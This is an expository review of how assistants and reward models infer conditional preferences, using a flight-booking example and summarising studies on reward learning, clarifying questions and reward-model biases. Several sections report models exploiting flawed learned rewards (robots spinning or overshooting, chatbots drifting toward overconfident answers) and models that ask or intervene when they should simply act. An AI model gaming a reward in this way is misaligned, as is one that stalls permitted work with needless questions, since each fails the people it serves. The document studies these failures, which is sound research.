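Conditions are hard to infer because people have good reason to leave them out. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) notes, in discussing instructions to robots, that speakers omit whatever they think the context makes clear. When both fares are on the screen and only $20 apart, a person doesn't need to add "as long as the fares are close."

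### Words that point and words that describe

Lin and colleagues assume that a speaker's words can do two jobs: point the listener to a particular flight, and describe tastes that will help with later bookings. Their model mixes the two:

p(words | θ) = α × p_action(words | θ) + (1 − α) × p_reward(words | θ)

Here θ is the list of weights that the speaker puts on airline, price and other features. In the action part, the speaker finds the best flight under θ and picks words that would lead a listener to it, so this part depends on the flights on offer. The reward part depends only on θ. The number α measures how much the speaker cares about today's booking compared with future ones, and Lin and colleagues set it to 0.5. The listener then reasons backwards by Bayes' rule:

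p(θ | words) ∝ p(words | θ) × p(θ)

Suppose the page shows a JetBlue flight at $350 and two flights on other airlines at about $200. The traveller asks for "the JetBlue flight". Say there are two possible explanations, equally likely beforehand: the traveller likes JetBlue, or the traveller likes expensive flights. Either way they want the same flight, and "the JetBlue flight" and "the expensive flight" identify it equally well. The action part therefore gives each phrase a 50% chance under both explanations. For the reward part, assume that people name their real taste 90% of the time. The chance of hearing "the JetBlue flight" is then

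- 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70 from a traveller who likes JetBlue;
- 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.30 from a traveller who likes expensive flights.

Dividing 0.70 by the sum of the two gives a 70% chance that the traveller likes JetBlue. If α were 1, the chance would stay at 50%, as if the program had seen only the chosen flight. If α were 0, it would be 90%.

The same arithmetic shows how much a listener can learn when a speaker leaves out a condition. Suppose JetBlue costs $220 and Delta costs $200. One traveller likes JetBlue at any price, and another likes it only when the fares are close. Both want the JetBlue flight, and either could call it "the JetBlue flight" or "the JetBlue flight, since the fares are close". If the conditional traveller always adds the condition when describing their tastes and the unconditional one never does, hearing just "the JetBlue flight" raises the chance of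 an unconditional preference from 50% to 75%. If the conditional traveller adds the condition only one time in ten, the chance rises to just 52%. So a listener can treat silence about fares as good evidence of an unconditional preference only if people usually mention such conditions, and they probably don't.

### What FlightPref tested

To test their model, Lin and colleagues paired online workers to play a flight-booking game and released the data as FlightPref. One worker played a customer and the other an assistant. The customer was assigned eight weights, each between −1 and 1, on features such as airline, price and number of stops. In every round the pair saw three flights. The customer described the best one in the first round, and after that the assistant could guess or ask for another description. A correct guess earned 25 points, asking lost 20 and a wrong guess lost 100, so customers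 had a reason to reveal preferences that would help later. The workers produced 2,568 utterances in 813 games. Lin and colleagues kept the 91 highest-scoring games for testing, which may make the results look better than they would on typical games, since these pairs communicated best.

The models had to infer the weights from the utterances and then choose one flight from each of 1,000 new sets of three. Accuracy is how often they picked the flight that was best under the true weights. Guessing at random would score 33%.

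| What the model uses | Accuracy on new sets |
|---|---|
| Only the flight that the words point to (α = 1) | 52.8% |
| Only the words as a description of tastes (α = 0) | 57.8% |
| Both (α = 0.5) | 59.1% |
| Whichever of the two partial models does better in each round | 62.9% |
| Three of the eight weights, known exactly | 60.2% |

Words helped most in the early rounds, because people tend to mention the features they care about most. In later rounds they repeat themselves, while each new choice of flight gives some information about every feature.

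A real assistant couldn't reach the 62.9%, because working out which partial model does better requires the true weights. But the figure suggests that a fixed α wastes information. Lin and colleagues ask what someone means by "i like the cheap jetblue flight". The person may like JetBlue in general, or may have named the airline only to identify a good flight. Lin and colleagues suggest that a future model could adjust to the wording or to what it knows about the user. The other flights on the page also help show which meaning is more likely. If only one flight is cheap, "the cheap flight" would have been enough, so adding the airline suggests that the person likes it. If two are cheap, the person may have named the airline only to tell them apart.

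The phrase can also be read conditionally, as meaning that the person likes JetBlue flights when they are cheap. FlightPref can't show whether a model would recognise this reading, because every customer's reward was a weighted sum of the eight features, with the same weights in every round. The study tests whether a model recovers those general weights. A model that does can switch from JetBlue to Delta as the fare gap grows, because a fixed trade-off between airline and fare is enough for that. But no customer valued an airline more on some flights than on others, or had a ranking that reversed like the passenger's window and aisle seats.

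Some customers used conditional language. One wrote "i prefer delta if affordable and low layovers", although the weights behind the remark were fixed. The customer seems to have been describing an ordinary trade-off. So neither the presence nor the absence of "if" proves whether a preference is conditional.

### How people infer preferences from choices

People also have to guess each other's tastes from limited evidence. *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017) compares two accounts of how they do it. In one, people imagine how someone with given tastes would choose, then reason backwards from the actual choice to the person's tastes, much like the listener above. In the other, they use rules of thumb based on visible features of the choice, such as "a person who picked the only lunch with an eggplant sandwich probably likes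 eggplant".

The backward-reasoning model uses the same choice formula as the Bradley-Terry model and adds up the utilities of the items in each option. In a simple example, each kind of candy is worth either 1 or 2 to the chooser, with a 40% chance of 2. The chance that candy X is worth 2 then depends on what the person chose it over:

| Choice | Chance that X is worth 2 |
|---|---|
| X over A and over B | 56% |
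| X over A | 51% |
| X with A, over B | 45% |
| X with A, over X with B | 40% |

In the third row, the person may have made the choice because of the second candy, so the choice is weaker evidence about X. Similarly, a traveller who took a JetBlue flight that was also the cheapest on the page may have taken it for the fare.

Jern and colleagues asked 43 students to rank 47 such choices by how strongly each suggested a liking for X. The model's ranking correlated at 0.98 with the students' average ranking. Another 42 students ranked choices involving electric shocks instead of candies, and the correlation was 0.90. On choices it hadn't been fitted to, a rival model with ten features averaged 0.77 for candies and 0.69 for shocks. A version designed to avoid overfitting averaged 0.85 and 0.88. The case for backward reasoning is therefore strong for candies but weak for shocks, where a single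 feature also predicted 21 of the 39 rankings analyzed better than the backward-reasoning model did.

In a later experiment, 30 participants treated repeated choices of the same candy as stronger evidence of a preference. This makes sense for judging how much someone likes something, but if someone repeatedly books JetBlue when fares match, we still can't tell whether they would pay $150 more for it.

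These experiments don't test conditions either, because the model adds up separate utilities. Jern and colleagues point out that this fails for a Blu-ray disc and a player, which are worth little without each other. They cite one earlier study in which people allowed for some combinations of this kind, and say more work is needed.

### When people name what mattered

People can say which features mattered to them, instead of leaving a system to infer it. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024), people compare two options as usual, then compare them feature by feature and describe which features decided their choice. The training loss gives equal weight to errors on whole options and errors on single features. The method also assumes that any feature a person doesn't mention was irrelevant, so it creates extra data by swapping the unmentioned features between the two options and keeping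 the person's answer.

In simulations with imaginary mushrooms, learning from descriptions as well as whole-option comparisons produced accurate rewards from fewer comparisons than learning from comparisons alone, especially when only one of six features mattered. It also helped with real descriptions from FlightPref, which GPT-4 converted into lists of relevant features. In a study with 36 people, those who gave both descriptions and comparisons reported no more frustration and did not take significantly longer, but with only 12 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

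The swapping step is risky when a preference has an unspoken condition. If the traveller picks JetBlue at $220 over Delta at $200 and mentions only the airline, the method adds an example in which JetBlue at $200 beats Delta at $220, which is correct. But if the traveller picks JetBlue at $200 over Delta at $350 and again mentions only the airline, the method adds an example in which JetBlue at $350 beats Delta at $200, which is false for this traveller. The method would then be treating the failure to mention price as evidence that the traveller prefers JetBlue regardless of price.

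*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* partly anticipates this. It distinguishes features that are irrelevant "in general" from those that are irrelevant "in this specific context", and adopts the second reading as more cautious. In practice, the method swaps only values that appear in the comparison. This rules out a $900 JetBlue fare that nobody saw, but not the $150 gap that was already in the comparison. Swapping only small differences would be safer, but someone would have to decide how small, and that threshold is the condition the learner was supposed to find.

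### Language models as listeners

Large language models can take in both choices and remarks, so they might be good at working out what a person wants. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they could do this from choices alone, using a simpler flight task. A simulated user chose among three flights in each of five rounds, and the model then predicted the user's choices from new sets. For comparison, an ideal assistant kept a probability for each of 624 possible users and updated it by Bayes' rule.

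The ideal assistant's accuracy rose from 58% after one round to 81% after five. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 45% to 51%, and the small open model Gemma 2 9B stayed at 37%. People playing the assistant went from 39% to 47%. The language models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures don't show how well current ones would do. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, untrained models often assumed that everyone wants the cheapest option. The user's own choices should have corrected this overgeneralisation.

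Training helped Gemma a lot. It reached 61% after five rounds when Qiu and colleagues trained it on the correct answers, and 76% when they trained it on the ideal assistant's guesses, including the wrong ones. The guesses probably teach the model how uncertain to be when it has seen little evidence. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined the same trained models. They found that the model trained on guesses agreed with the ideal assistant's recommendations 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the model trained on correct answers. Its internal activity also carried more accurate information about the user's preferences.

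But the ideal assistant, like FlightPref, never considers a user whose weights depend on the situation, because each of the 624 users has one fixed weight for each feature. A language model that copied the assistant perfectly would learn not to consider such users either. *Inferring the Unspoken* leaves more room for conditions. Its system uses examples of a user's behaviour to write out their preference in words, then plans with that statement. The statement can include a condition such as "when the fares are close", which a list of fixed weights can't express.

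### When a question is worth asking

If the evidence doesn't reveal the condition, an assistant can ask about it. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, measure the value of a question by how much the answer should improve the outcome:

value of asking = expected utility of the best action after the answer − expected utility of the best action now

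Suppose the assistant thinks that flying JetBlue is worth $10, $30 or $100 extra to the traveller, with equal probability. The value of asking which it is depends on today's fares:

| Extra cost of JetBlue | Best booking without asking | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | JetBlue | $0 |
| $20 | JetBlue | $3.33 |
| $50 | Delta | $16.67 |
| $150 | Delta | $0 |

At a gap of $50, for instance, asking helps only if JetBlue turns out to be worth $100. There is a one-in-three chance of that, and the traveller then gains $50. At a gap of $5 or $150, the answer wouldn't change the booking. If avoiding an interruption is worth $5 to the traveller, the assistant should ask at $50 but not at $20. This calculation counts only today's booking, so it understates the value of an answer the assistant can reuse.

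Pranav M R and colleagues trained a small language model to ask such questions about images people wanted it to create. They took detailed image descriptions, hid some of the details, and rewarded the model for recovering them by questioning simulated users. In 456 sessions with 76 people, the trained assistant helped users match a reference image significantly better than the untrained one did, with significantly fewer questions and in less time. However, these users had the complete image in front of them, whereas a traveller may never have thought about what they would do if JetBlue cost $150 more.

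A question must also be able to reveal a condition. The flight assistant in *Value of Information* (2026) asks a multiple-choice question about a single aspect of the user's preference. "Do you prefer a window or an aisle seat?" won't reveal that the answer depends on the time of day unless the question mentions the time. The film recommender in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) picks the most informative of 190 possible comparisons, but it can't represent a conditional answer because it interprets answers with a Bradley-Terry model that has eight fixed weights.

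### Do language models ask at the right time?

*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on a rule that the zeros in the table illustrate. If one action is acceptable under every preference that fits what the user said, the model should act. If no action is acceptable under all of them, it should ask. If the request is impossible, it should propose a change to the constraints. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made the right decision in 92.6% of 4,320 tasks. The tasks came in pairs with a similar gap or constraint, which made intervention (asking or proposing a change) necessary in only one of the two. The model got both right in 85.6% of pairs.

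Of its 321 errors, 303 were on tasks where it should simply have acted, as were 468 of the 551 errors by Anthropic's Claude 5 Sonnet. The prompt was part of the problem, since on a separate set of 540 pairs, spelling out what each kind of answer must contain raised GPT-6 Astra's share of fully correct pairs of decisions from 77% to 98%.

These results might suggest that models ask too often, but *Let Me Clarify* (2026) describes clarifying questions as still scarce in practice. Both can be true, because the situations differ. In Li and colleagues' preference tasks, the user's ranking has a visible gap, and the model must decide whether it matters. With a statement like "I like JetBlue", the model must first recognize that there may be an unstated condition. Even a stated condition may need a question if it contains a vague word such as "close". *Let Me Clarify* uses questions to find out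 what such vague descriptions mean to a particular user.

Models can also notice that a speaker is hard to interpret and still misjudge when to ask for clarification. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) gave models instructions from two speakers, only one of whom left out details that the models could safely infer. Every model noticed that this speaker was easier to follow. But some models still guessed confidently when asking carried only a small penalty, while others accepted a penalty to question the reliable speaker.

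The hardest conditions to ask about are those the user hasn't thought of yet. *AcCoRD* (2026) tests shopping and travel assistants on several kinds of preference, including "triggered" ones, which simulated users form only after the assistant mentions something relevant. For example, a traveller may realise they want checked luggage only when they see a fare that includes it. The best of the five models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025, satisfied every preference in at most 29% of shopping tasks and 21% of travel tasks. In the travel tasks it completed, it scored 0.88 out of 1 on ordinary unstated preferences and 0.65 on triggered ones. In shopping, the scores were 0.80 and 0.23. Prompting the models to consider their uncertainty before each step did not consistently help.

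The simulated users deflected general questions about triggered preferences because the researchers had told them to, so the benchmark can't show how often real people do this. Still, a traveller who has only seen similar fares may have no ready answer to "When do you prefer JetBlue?" They can more easily answer "JetBlue is $350 today and Delta is $200. Do you still want JetBlue?"

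## How training on comparisons loses a condition

Reward models seldom get to ask the traveller a question like that. Most learn from a fixed set of past comparisons, and the condition about fares can go missing for three different reasons:

- the model's inputs leave out the fares;
- the inputs include the fares, but the model's form can't express the rule;
- the fares never differed enough in the data for the condition to matter.

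The remedy depends on why the condition was lost. Recording the fares doesn't help if they were always close to each other, and collecting more varied trips doesn't help if the model doesn't take fares as an input.

### Fares that were always close

Suppose a reward model takes both fares as inputs, but the gap was under $30 on all 100 training trips. The traveller flew JetBlue on 95 of them and Delta on the other five. The model could learn either of these rules:

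- **Unconditional:** JetBlue always leads by 2.9 points.
- **Conditional:** JetBlue leads by 2.9 points if it costs at most $30 more, and trails by 2.9 points otherwise.

Both rules predict a 95% chance of JetBlue on every training trip, so they have the same training loss, about 19.9. More trips of this kind wouldn't distinguish them, nor would testing on trips held out from the same records. But when JetBlue costs $150 more, the unconditional rule still gives it a 95% chance, while the conditional rule gives it 5%.

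The video game CoinRun creates the same ambiguity, because the coin the player must collect is always on the right. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) notes that AI agents trained on the game can confuse running to the right with getting the coin.

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "measurable preferences" for the features that vary between the paired replies in a dataset. If both replies in every pair reflect secular values, or both reflect traditional ones, the judges' choices can't show which values they prefer. The way developers generate replies therefore limits what they can learn from those choices. In two of the datasets the paper examines, PRISM and Community Alignment, people were given the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's replies came from 21 language models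 and differ mainly in style, tone and willingness to discuss the topic. Community Alignment's came from one model, which was asked for four replies with diverse values, and they differ more in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or budget options.

### Rules that the model can't express

Now suppose the data are complete and varied, but the model adds up a separate score for each feature. Such a model can't represent the passenger who wants an aisle seat by day and a window seat overnight. If 80% of their flights are in the daytime, the best fit scores the aisle higher than the window by the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.4 points. The model then predicts an 80% chance that the passenger will choose the aisle on an overnight flight, although they always choose the window.

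Neural networks can combine features, so this is seldom an absolute barrier for modern reward models. But a network that can express a rule may still fail to learn it. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained networks on comparisons of simulated robot behaviour. In one task, a robot had to scratch an itch on a person's arm. A scratch counted only if the tool touched the right spot, had moved far enough since the last contact, and didn't press too hard.

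The network received all the information it needed to check these conditions, yet robots trained on its scores didn't learn to scratch. Adding data, enlarging the network and removing irrelevant inputs didn't solve the problem. Performance rose sharply only when Tien and colleagues added an input that directly indicated whether the robot had scratched. They suspect the network had learned simpler correlations instead of a rule in which each variable matters only in a particular context.

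### Fares that nobody recorded

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) work out what a reward model learns from judgements that depend on hidden context, such as the judge's identity, the day of the week or the criterion the judge applied.

Say fares are close on 70% of our traveller's trips, and JetBlue is then better by 1 unit of utility. On the other 30%, JetBlue costs far more and is worse by 10. The traveller always takes the better flight, but the record shows only the airline. JetBlue wins 70% of the comparisons, so a Bradley-Terry model gives it a lead of

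u(JetBlue) − u(Delta) = ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85

The difference in expected utility, which is the average over all trips, is

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−10) = −2.3

The model therefore recommends JetBlue every time, although the traveller would do better by always flying Delta. Each trip counts as one comparison, however much is at stake. Noise in the choices wouldn't help much. If the traveller sometimes took the worse flight, with the probability the Bradley-Terry formula gives for each trip's difference in utility, JetBlue would still win 51% of the comparisons and lead by 0.05 points.

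Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises college applicants. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. Training on users' comparisons of answers makes the chatbot mention the grants less. This helps the majority slightly and can badly hurt the students who need the money.

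Using expected utility instead would not restore the condition. A learner given the −2.3 but not the fares would book Delta on every trip. Flying JetBlue only when fares are close would gain the traveller an average of 0.7 units per trip over always booking Delta.

### Why the scores follow the Borda count

When there are more than two options, the result depends on how often each option beats the others. The Borda count of an option a, named after a voting rule, is its average chance of winning against the n options in the set:

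BC(a) = (1/n) × Σ p(a over c), summed over every option c

The sum includes the comparison of *a* with itself, for which the chance is one half. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training ranks options in order of their Borda counts, assuming unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model that can give each option any score.

The proof uses the fact that at the best fit, no small change in any score can reduce the training loss. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to a's score to zero gives

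Σ predicted p(a over c) = Σ actual p(a over c)

In other words, the model predicts the right total number of wins for each option, even if it gets individual pairs wrong. The actual total is n times the Borda count. The predicted total for an option depends on its own score and on the fixed list of all the scores, and it rises with its own score. An option with a higher score must therefore have a higher Borda count, and the reverse is also true. (Developers often add a penalty on large scores. This adds a term that also rises with the option's score, so the argument still works.)

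The Borda ranking can differ from expected utility even when the majority is right about every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues show this with three options whose utilities depend on the hidden context:

| Option | Utility | Expected utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 in 60% of cases, otherwise 0 | 6 | 0.57 |
| b | 3 in 90% of cases, otherwise 1 | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| c | always 2 | 2 | 0.33 |

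Option a beats each of the other two options, b and c, 60% of the time, and b beats c 90% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these comparisons ranks b first because b beats c so reliably, but it would rank a first if c were not in the data. The scores the model assigns to two options can therefore depend on a third, even though the model assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives.

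With two options, the rankings agree if the more common circumstance also has the larger total effect on utility. In the airline example, they agree if JetBlue is worse by less than 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, on the expensive trips. For larger sets, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the rankings agree if hidden context adds random noise to each option's utility, independently and with the same distribution for every option, and the noise meets a mild technical condition. Ordinary slips of judgement might fit this description, but the traveller's condition doesn't, because a large fare gap counts against JetBlue in particular.

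No algorithm can recover expected utility from comparisons alone. If JetBlue were worse by 2 instead of 10 on the expensive trips, the traveller would make the same choices, but JetBlue would have the higher expected utility, by 0.1. The learner would need other data, such as the fares or how strongly the traveller felt about each choice.

### Estimating a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which estimates a range of possible utilities for each option instead of a single score. In one version, the model gives each option a mean m and a standard deviation s. When a judge prefers a to b, the training loss is

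−log Φ((m(a) − m(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so Φ of the fraction is the chance that a random draw for a exceeds one for b. Another version assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced levels of utility. Either model can report how much of the variation in utility its inputs explain:

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within options)

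A low r² suggests that hidden context has a large effect.

The researchers first tried this on artificial options numbered from 0 to 1. Each option below 0.8 had a utility equal to its number. For the rest, a hidden coin flip made the utility either twice the number or zero, so the expected utility still equaled the number. But the Borda count fell from about 0.9 just below the threshold to about 0.45 just above it. The scores from ordinary training closely followed the Borda count, which ranked option 0.75 above option 0.95. Distributional learning correctly estimated a wide spread for the options that depended on the coin.

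The researchers then used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which contains pairs of chatbot replies. Judges had chosen the more helpful reply in some pairs and the less harmful one in others. A model trained on all the pairs doesn't receive the criterion as an input. But the prompts often revealed which criterion applied, so the researchers used GPT-3.5 to relabel half the data by the opposite criterion.

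To test the models, they collected 187 pairs of replies to "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. One reply in each pair was safe and the other harmful. The table also shows how often each model agreed with human judges about which reply to a harmless prompt was more helpful.

| Model | Training data | Preferred the harmful reply | Agreed on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
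| Ordinary | helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, cautious | both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten levels | both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten levels, cautious | both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious versions rank replies by a near-worst case, the utility that a reply has only a 1% chance of falling below. A harmful reply to a jailbreak may be helpful by one criterion and terrible by the other, so its estimated utility has a wide spread and a poor worst case. Estimating the spread reduced the preference for harmful replies only when the researchers used it to rank replies this way.

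The r² values also fell when the criterion was hidden. The version with a mean and spread had an r² of 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on both together. The version with ten levels had values of 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. A single value is hard to interpret, since 0.53 came from the mixed data in one version and from the harmlessness data alone in the other.

A low r² or a wide spread suggests that a condition is missing but doesn't identify it. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend that developers read the replies with wide spreads and look for the cause. Caution can't fully replace finding the missing condition. A booking program that judged JetBlue by its worst trips would never book it, even on the 70% of trips where the traveller prefers it.

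The method also needs enough different comparisons. If the data contain only JetBlue and Delta, a 70% win rate fits a lead of 0.52 with a combined spread of 1 just as well as a lead of 5.2 with a combined spread of 10. The learner therefore can't distinguish a weak, steady preference from a strong one that often reverses.

### Rules learned from correlated features

A learner may also have the right feature among its inputs but rely on another that usually accompanies it. Tien and colleagues call this causal confusion. They gave reward models 52,326 comparisons for each of three simulated robot tasks, and all the information needed to work out the true reward. They then trained robots on the learned rewards and, as a baseline, on the true ones.

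| Task | Accuracy on test comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In nearly all the feeding examples, the spoon approached the patient's mouth from the front, so moving it further in that direction brought it closer to the mouth. The reward model learned to score movement in that direction highly, and gave its highest scores to robots that moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. It overgeneralised a rule that holds only while the spoon is in front of the face.

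In the training data for the reaching task, good performance was slightly correlated with fast joint movement. The robot learned to fold its arm and spin. The learned reward gave this behaviour an average of 45 points and successful reaching 3.4, so the problem was the reward and not the robot's training.

Tien and colleagues also tested what happened when the model couldn't observe the food on the spoon. The robot's feeding success rate fell from 97% to 4%, because it moved the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. With the true reward, a robot that couldn't observe the food still succeeded 99% of the time. The information was essential for learning what to reward, although the robot didn't need it to do the task.

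### Longer, more technical and more confident

Reward models for chatbots learn similar rules about style. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) attributes these models' preference for long replies to a mistaken assumption that people always prefer them. People may well prefer a longer reply when the extra words answer their question, but a model that learns the preference without this condition will also reward padding.

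In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested how far reward models rely on such features. They rewrote replies to make them longer, vaguer, more flattering, more technical or more like a list, while trying to keep everything else the same, and compared the choices of four reward models with those of human judges. For jargon and vagueness, the models disagreed with the human majority on more than half the pairs.

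The training data contained only a weak preference for jargon. When just one reply in a pair used it, people had chosen that reply 54.4% of the time. Across all five features, having more of the feature correlated on average at +0.36 with the reward models' choices on the rewritten pairs, but at −0.12 with people's choices. This suggests that training turned small correlations into strong general rules. Bharadwaj and colleagues acknowledge that people may notice jargon more when it's the only thing that has changed, which could explain some of the difference.

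Lists were an exception. The reward models strongly preferred them, but so did the judges, and the two disagreed on only about 15% of pairs. So a strong preference for a feature isn't by itself evidence that a model has lost a condition.

Trying to remove one general rule from a reward model can produce the opposite rule. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems, with a concise and a wordy version of each correct answer. An older model was more likely to prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one if the correct answer was wordy. Several newer models, trained on data curated to remove the preference for length, had the opposite bias and were more likely to prefer a short wrong answer to a correct one if the correct answer was wordy.

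*Selective Tie Learning* (2026) describes a different approach, which trains models on ties between replies.

According to earlier work cited in *Selective Tie Learning*, models come to rely on an irrelevant feature when the preferred replies have more of it on average, or when it correlates with real quality. Training on ties reduces this reliance. However, a tie between a long reply and a short one shows only that length didn't matter for that prompt, and a model could overgeneralise from the tie too.

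Movva and colleagues found several preferences that probably depend on the prompts. In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowered a reply's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. Three-quarters of the judges described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation. The examples suggest that sustainability wasn't relevant to what the users had asked. Movva and colleagues warn developers not to let a reward model penalise sustainability on prompts where it matters.

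Flippant jokes raised a reply's chance of winning on Reddit but lowered it in HH-RLHF. If developers combine the two datasets without recording where each comparison came from, the source becomes hidden context, and the Borda theorem suggests that the audience with more comparisons will tend to determine how the model scores jokes. Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that pooling preferences also blurs differences in users' circumstances. For example, a software engineer fixing live code and a student learning to program want different explanations.

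### Why optimisation finds the exceptions

An overgeneralised rule may do little harm while a model only scores ordinary options, but it becomes more dangerous when a system searches for the option with the highest score. Suppose a program learns from flights with similar fares that more legroom is better. If it then searches every flight on sale for the most legroom, it will book a first-class seat for thousands of dollars. Legroom costs money, so the flights with the highest scores are the least likely to meet the condition that fares are similar.

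Chatbot training involves a similar search. Developers usually train the chatbot to earn a high reward while penalising it for moving too far from its original behaviour. The ideal result of this training, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, set out, is

new chance of a reply ∝ old chance × exp(score / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose β is 1, and one reply in a thousand is of a kind that the reward model scores seven points too high. If all other replies score the same, training multiplies the odds of the overrated kind by about 1,100, so it makes up roughly half of the new replies. A test on the original replies would hardly register the error, because it affected only one in a thousand.

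The robots failed in the same way. Their reward models were accurate on behaviour like that in the training data, but the robots found behaviour outside it that scored higher. Tien and colleagues added a penalty for leaving the range of the training data, but the robot exploited the new reward too and performed even worse.

Lamparth and colleagues show how a correction can fail during optimisation. They trained a small chatbot with a reward model and subtracted points for length. With the largest penalty, the average reply shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (words or parts of words), as intended. But the chatbot's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty had changed neither confidence nor accuracy. They point out that penalising length discourages hedging, and that reward models already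 give confident answers higher scores.

They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test replies can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the problem to another feature, even if the test includes the true rewards. So developers have to examine the replies the system produces after optimising against the corrected reward.

### Can general knowledge supply the condition?

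When "always JetBlue" and "JetBlue within $30" fit the training comparisons equally well, a reward model built on a large language model could still favour the conditional rule, because language models already encode a lot about people. The comparisons may not have included a $150 fare gap, but the language model's training text presumably showed that travellers care about price.

There is some evidence that models can infer a missing criterion from the text they are given. Before Siththaranjan and colleagues relabelled their data, the models inferred it from the prompts, and scored replies to harmful prompts by harmlessness and replies to ordinary ones by helpfulness. Replies can also contain clues. Movva and colleagues found that including the prompt didn't improve their predictions of people's choices, and suggest that a reply such as "For a trip to Rome under $1000" already reveals what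 the user asked for.

Fein and colleagues found that all five of their reward models preferred confident wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. After the researchers removed a direction in each model's internal activity that corresponded to hedging, the models preferred direct answers on questions where they had ranked the correct answer first, and hedged answers where they hadn't. The models evidently contained information about when hedging was appropriate, but a general preference against hedging had overridden it.

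A model's general knowledge can also include rules that are too broad. In Google's flight study, language models with no training on the task often acted as if everyone wants the cheapest ticket. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested three large models from 2024 and 2025 as judges, without training them on the preference data. The models chose the more flattering reply about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Newer models may do better, but these results are a reason not to assume that broad knowledge is enough.

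Even a model with perfect general knowledge couldn't apply a condition about fares unless it was given the fares or could infer them. It also couldn't determine whether a particular traveller's limit is $30 or $100 just from the fact that most travellers care about price. When a model gets a preference wrong, it is hard to tell whether it lacked the condition or failed to apply it, unless the test states the condition.

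## Whether reward models follow a condition that is stated

We can test whether a reward model can apply a condition by stating the condition and seeing whether the model's choice changes. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) did this for chatbot replies in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*. They argue that many of the judgements behind reward models are non-basic in Sen's sense. A doctor and a patient may need different answers to the same medical question, and good advice about etiquette varies from place to place. Two people who compare the same replies can agree as little as 65% of the time, perhaps partly because they imagine different users.

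### Two sources of error

Pitis and colleagues separate two mistakes that a reward model can make: misjudging which context applies, and misjudging what people prefer in that context. Let Δ_z be how much better the first of two replies is in context z, and let p(z) be the chance of that context given the user's request. The average advantage of the first reply is

Δ = Σ p(z) Δ_z

Write the model's estimates with hats, as p̂(z) and Δ̂_z. (Ordinary training never produces these estimates separately, but the analysis treats the model's scores as if they came from them.) Adding and subtracting Σ p(z) Δ̂_z splits the model's error into two sums:

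Δ − Δ̂ = Σ p(z) (Δ_z − Δ̂_z) + Σ Δ̂_z (p(z) − p̂(z))

The size of a sum is at most the total size of its terms, so

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ Σ p(z) |Δ_z − Δ̂_z| + Σ |Δ̂_z| |p(z) − p̂(z)|

The first sum on the right is the error in judging preferences within each context, and the second is the error in judging which context applies.

For the traveller in the example, JetBlue is better by 1 unit on the 70% of trips with close fares and worse by 10 on the rest, an average of −2.3. If a model without access to the fares estimates that they are close on 90% of trips, and that JetBlue is worse by only 6 on the rest, its average is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 6 = 0.3, so it recommends JetBlue. Of the total error of 2.6, 1.2 comes from underestimating how much the traveller dislikes the expensive flights, and 1.4 from overestimating how often fares are close. Both errors favour JetBlue, so they add up. Errors in opposite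 directions would partly cancel, making the total smaller than the bound.

If someone tells the model which context applies, and the model uses that information, the second sum disappears. This helps only if the model judges preferences well within a stated context, which Pitis and colleagues set out to measure.

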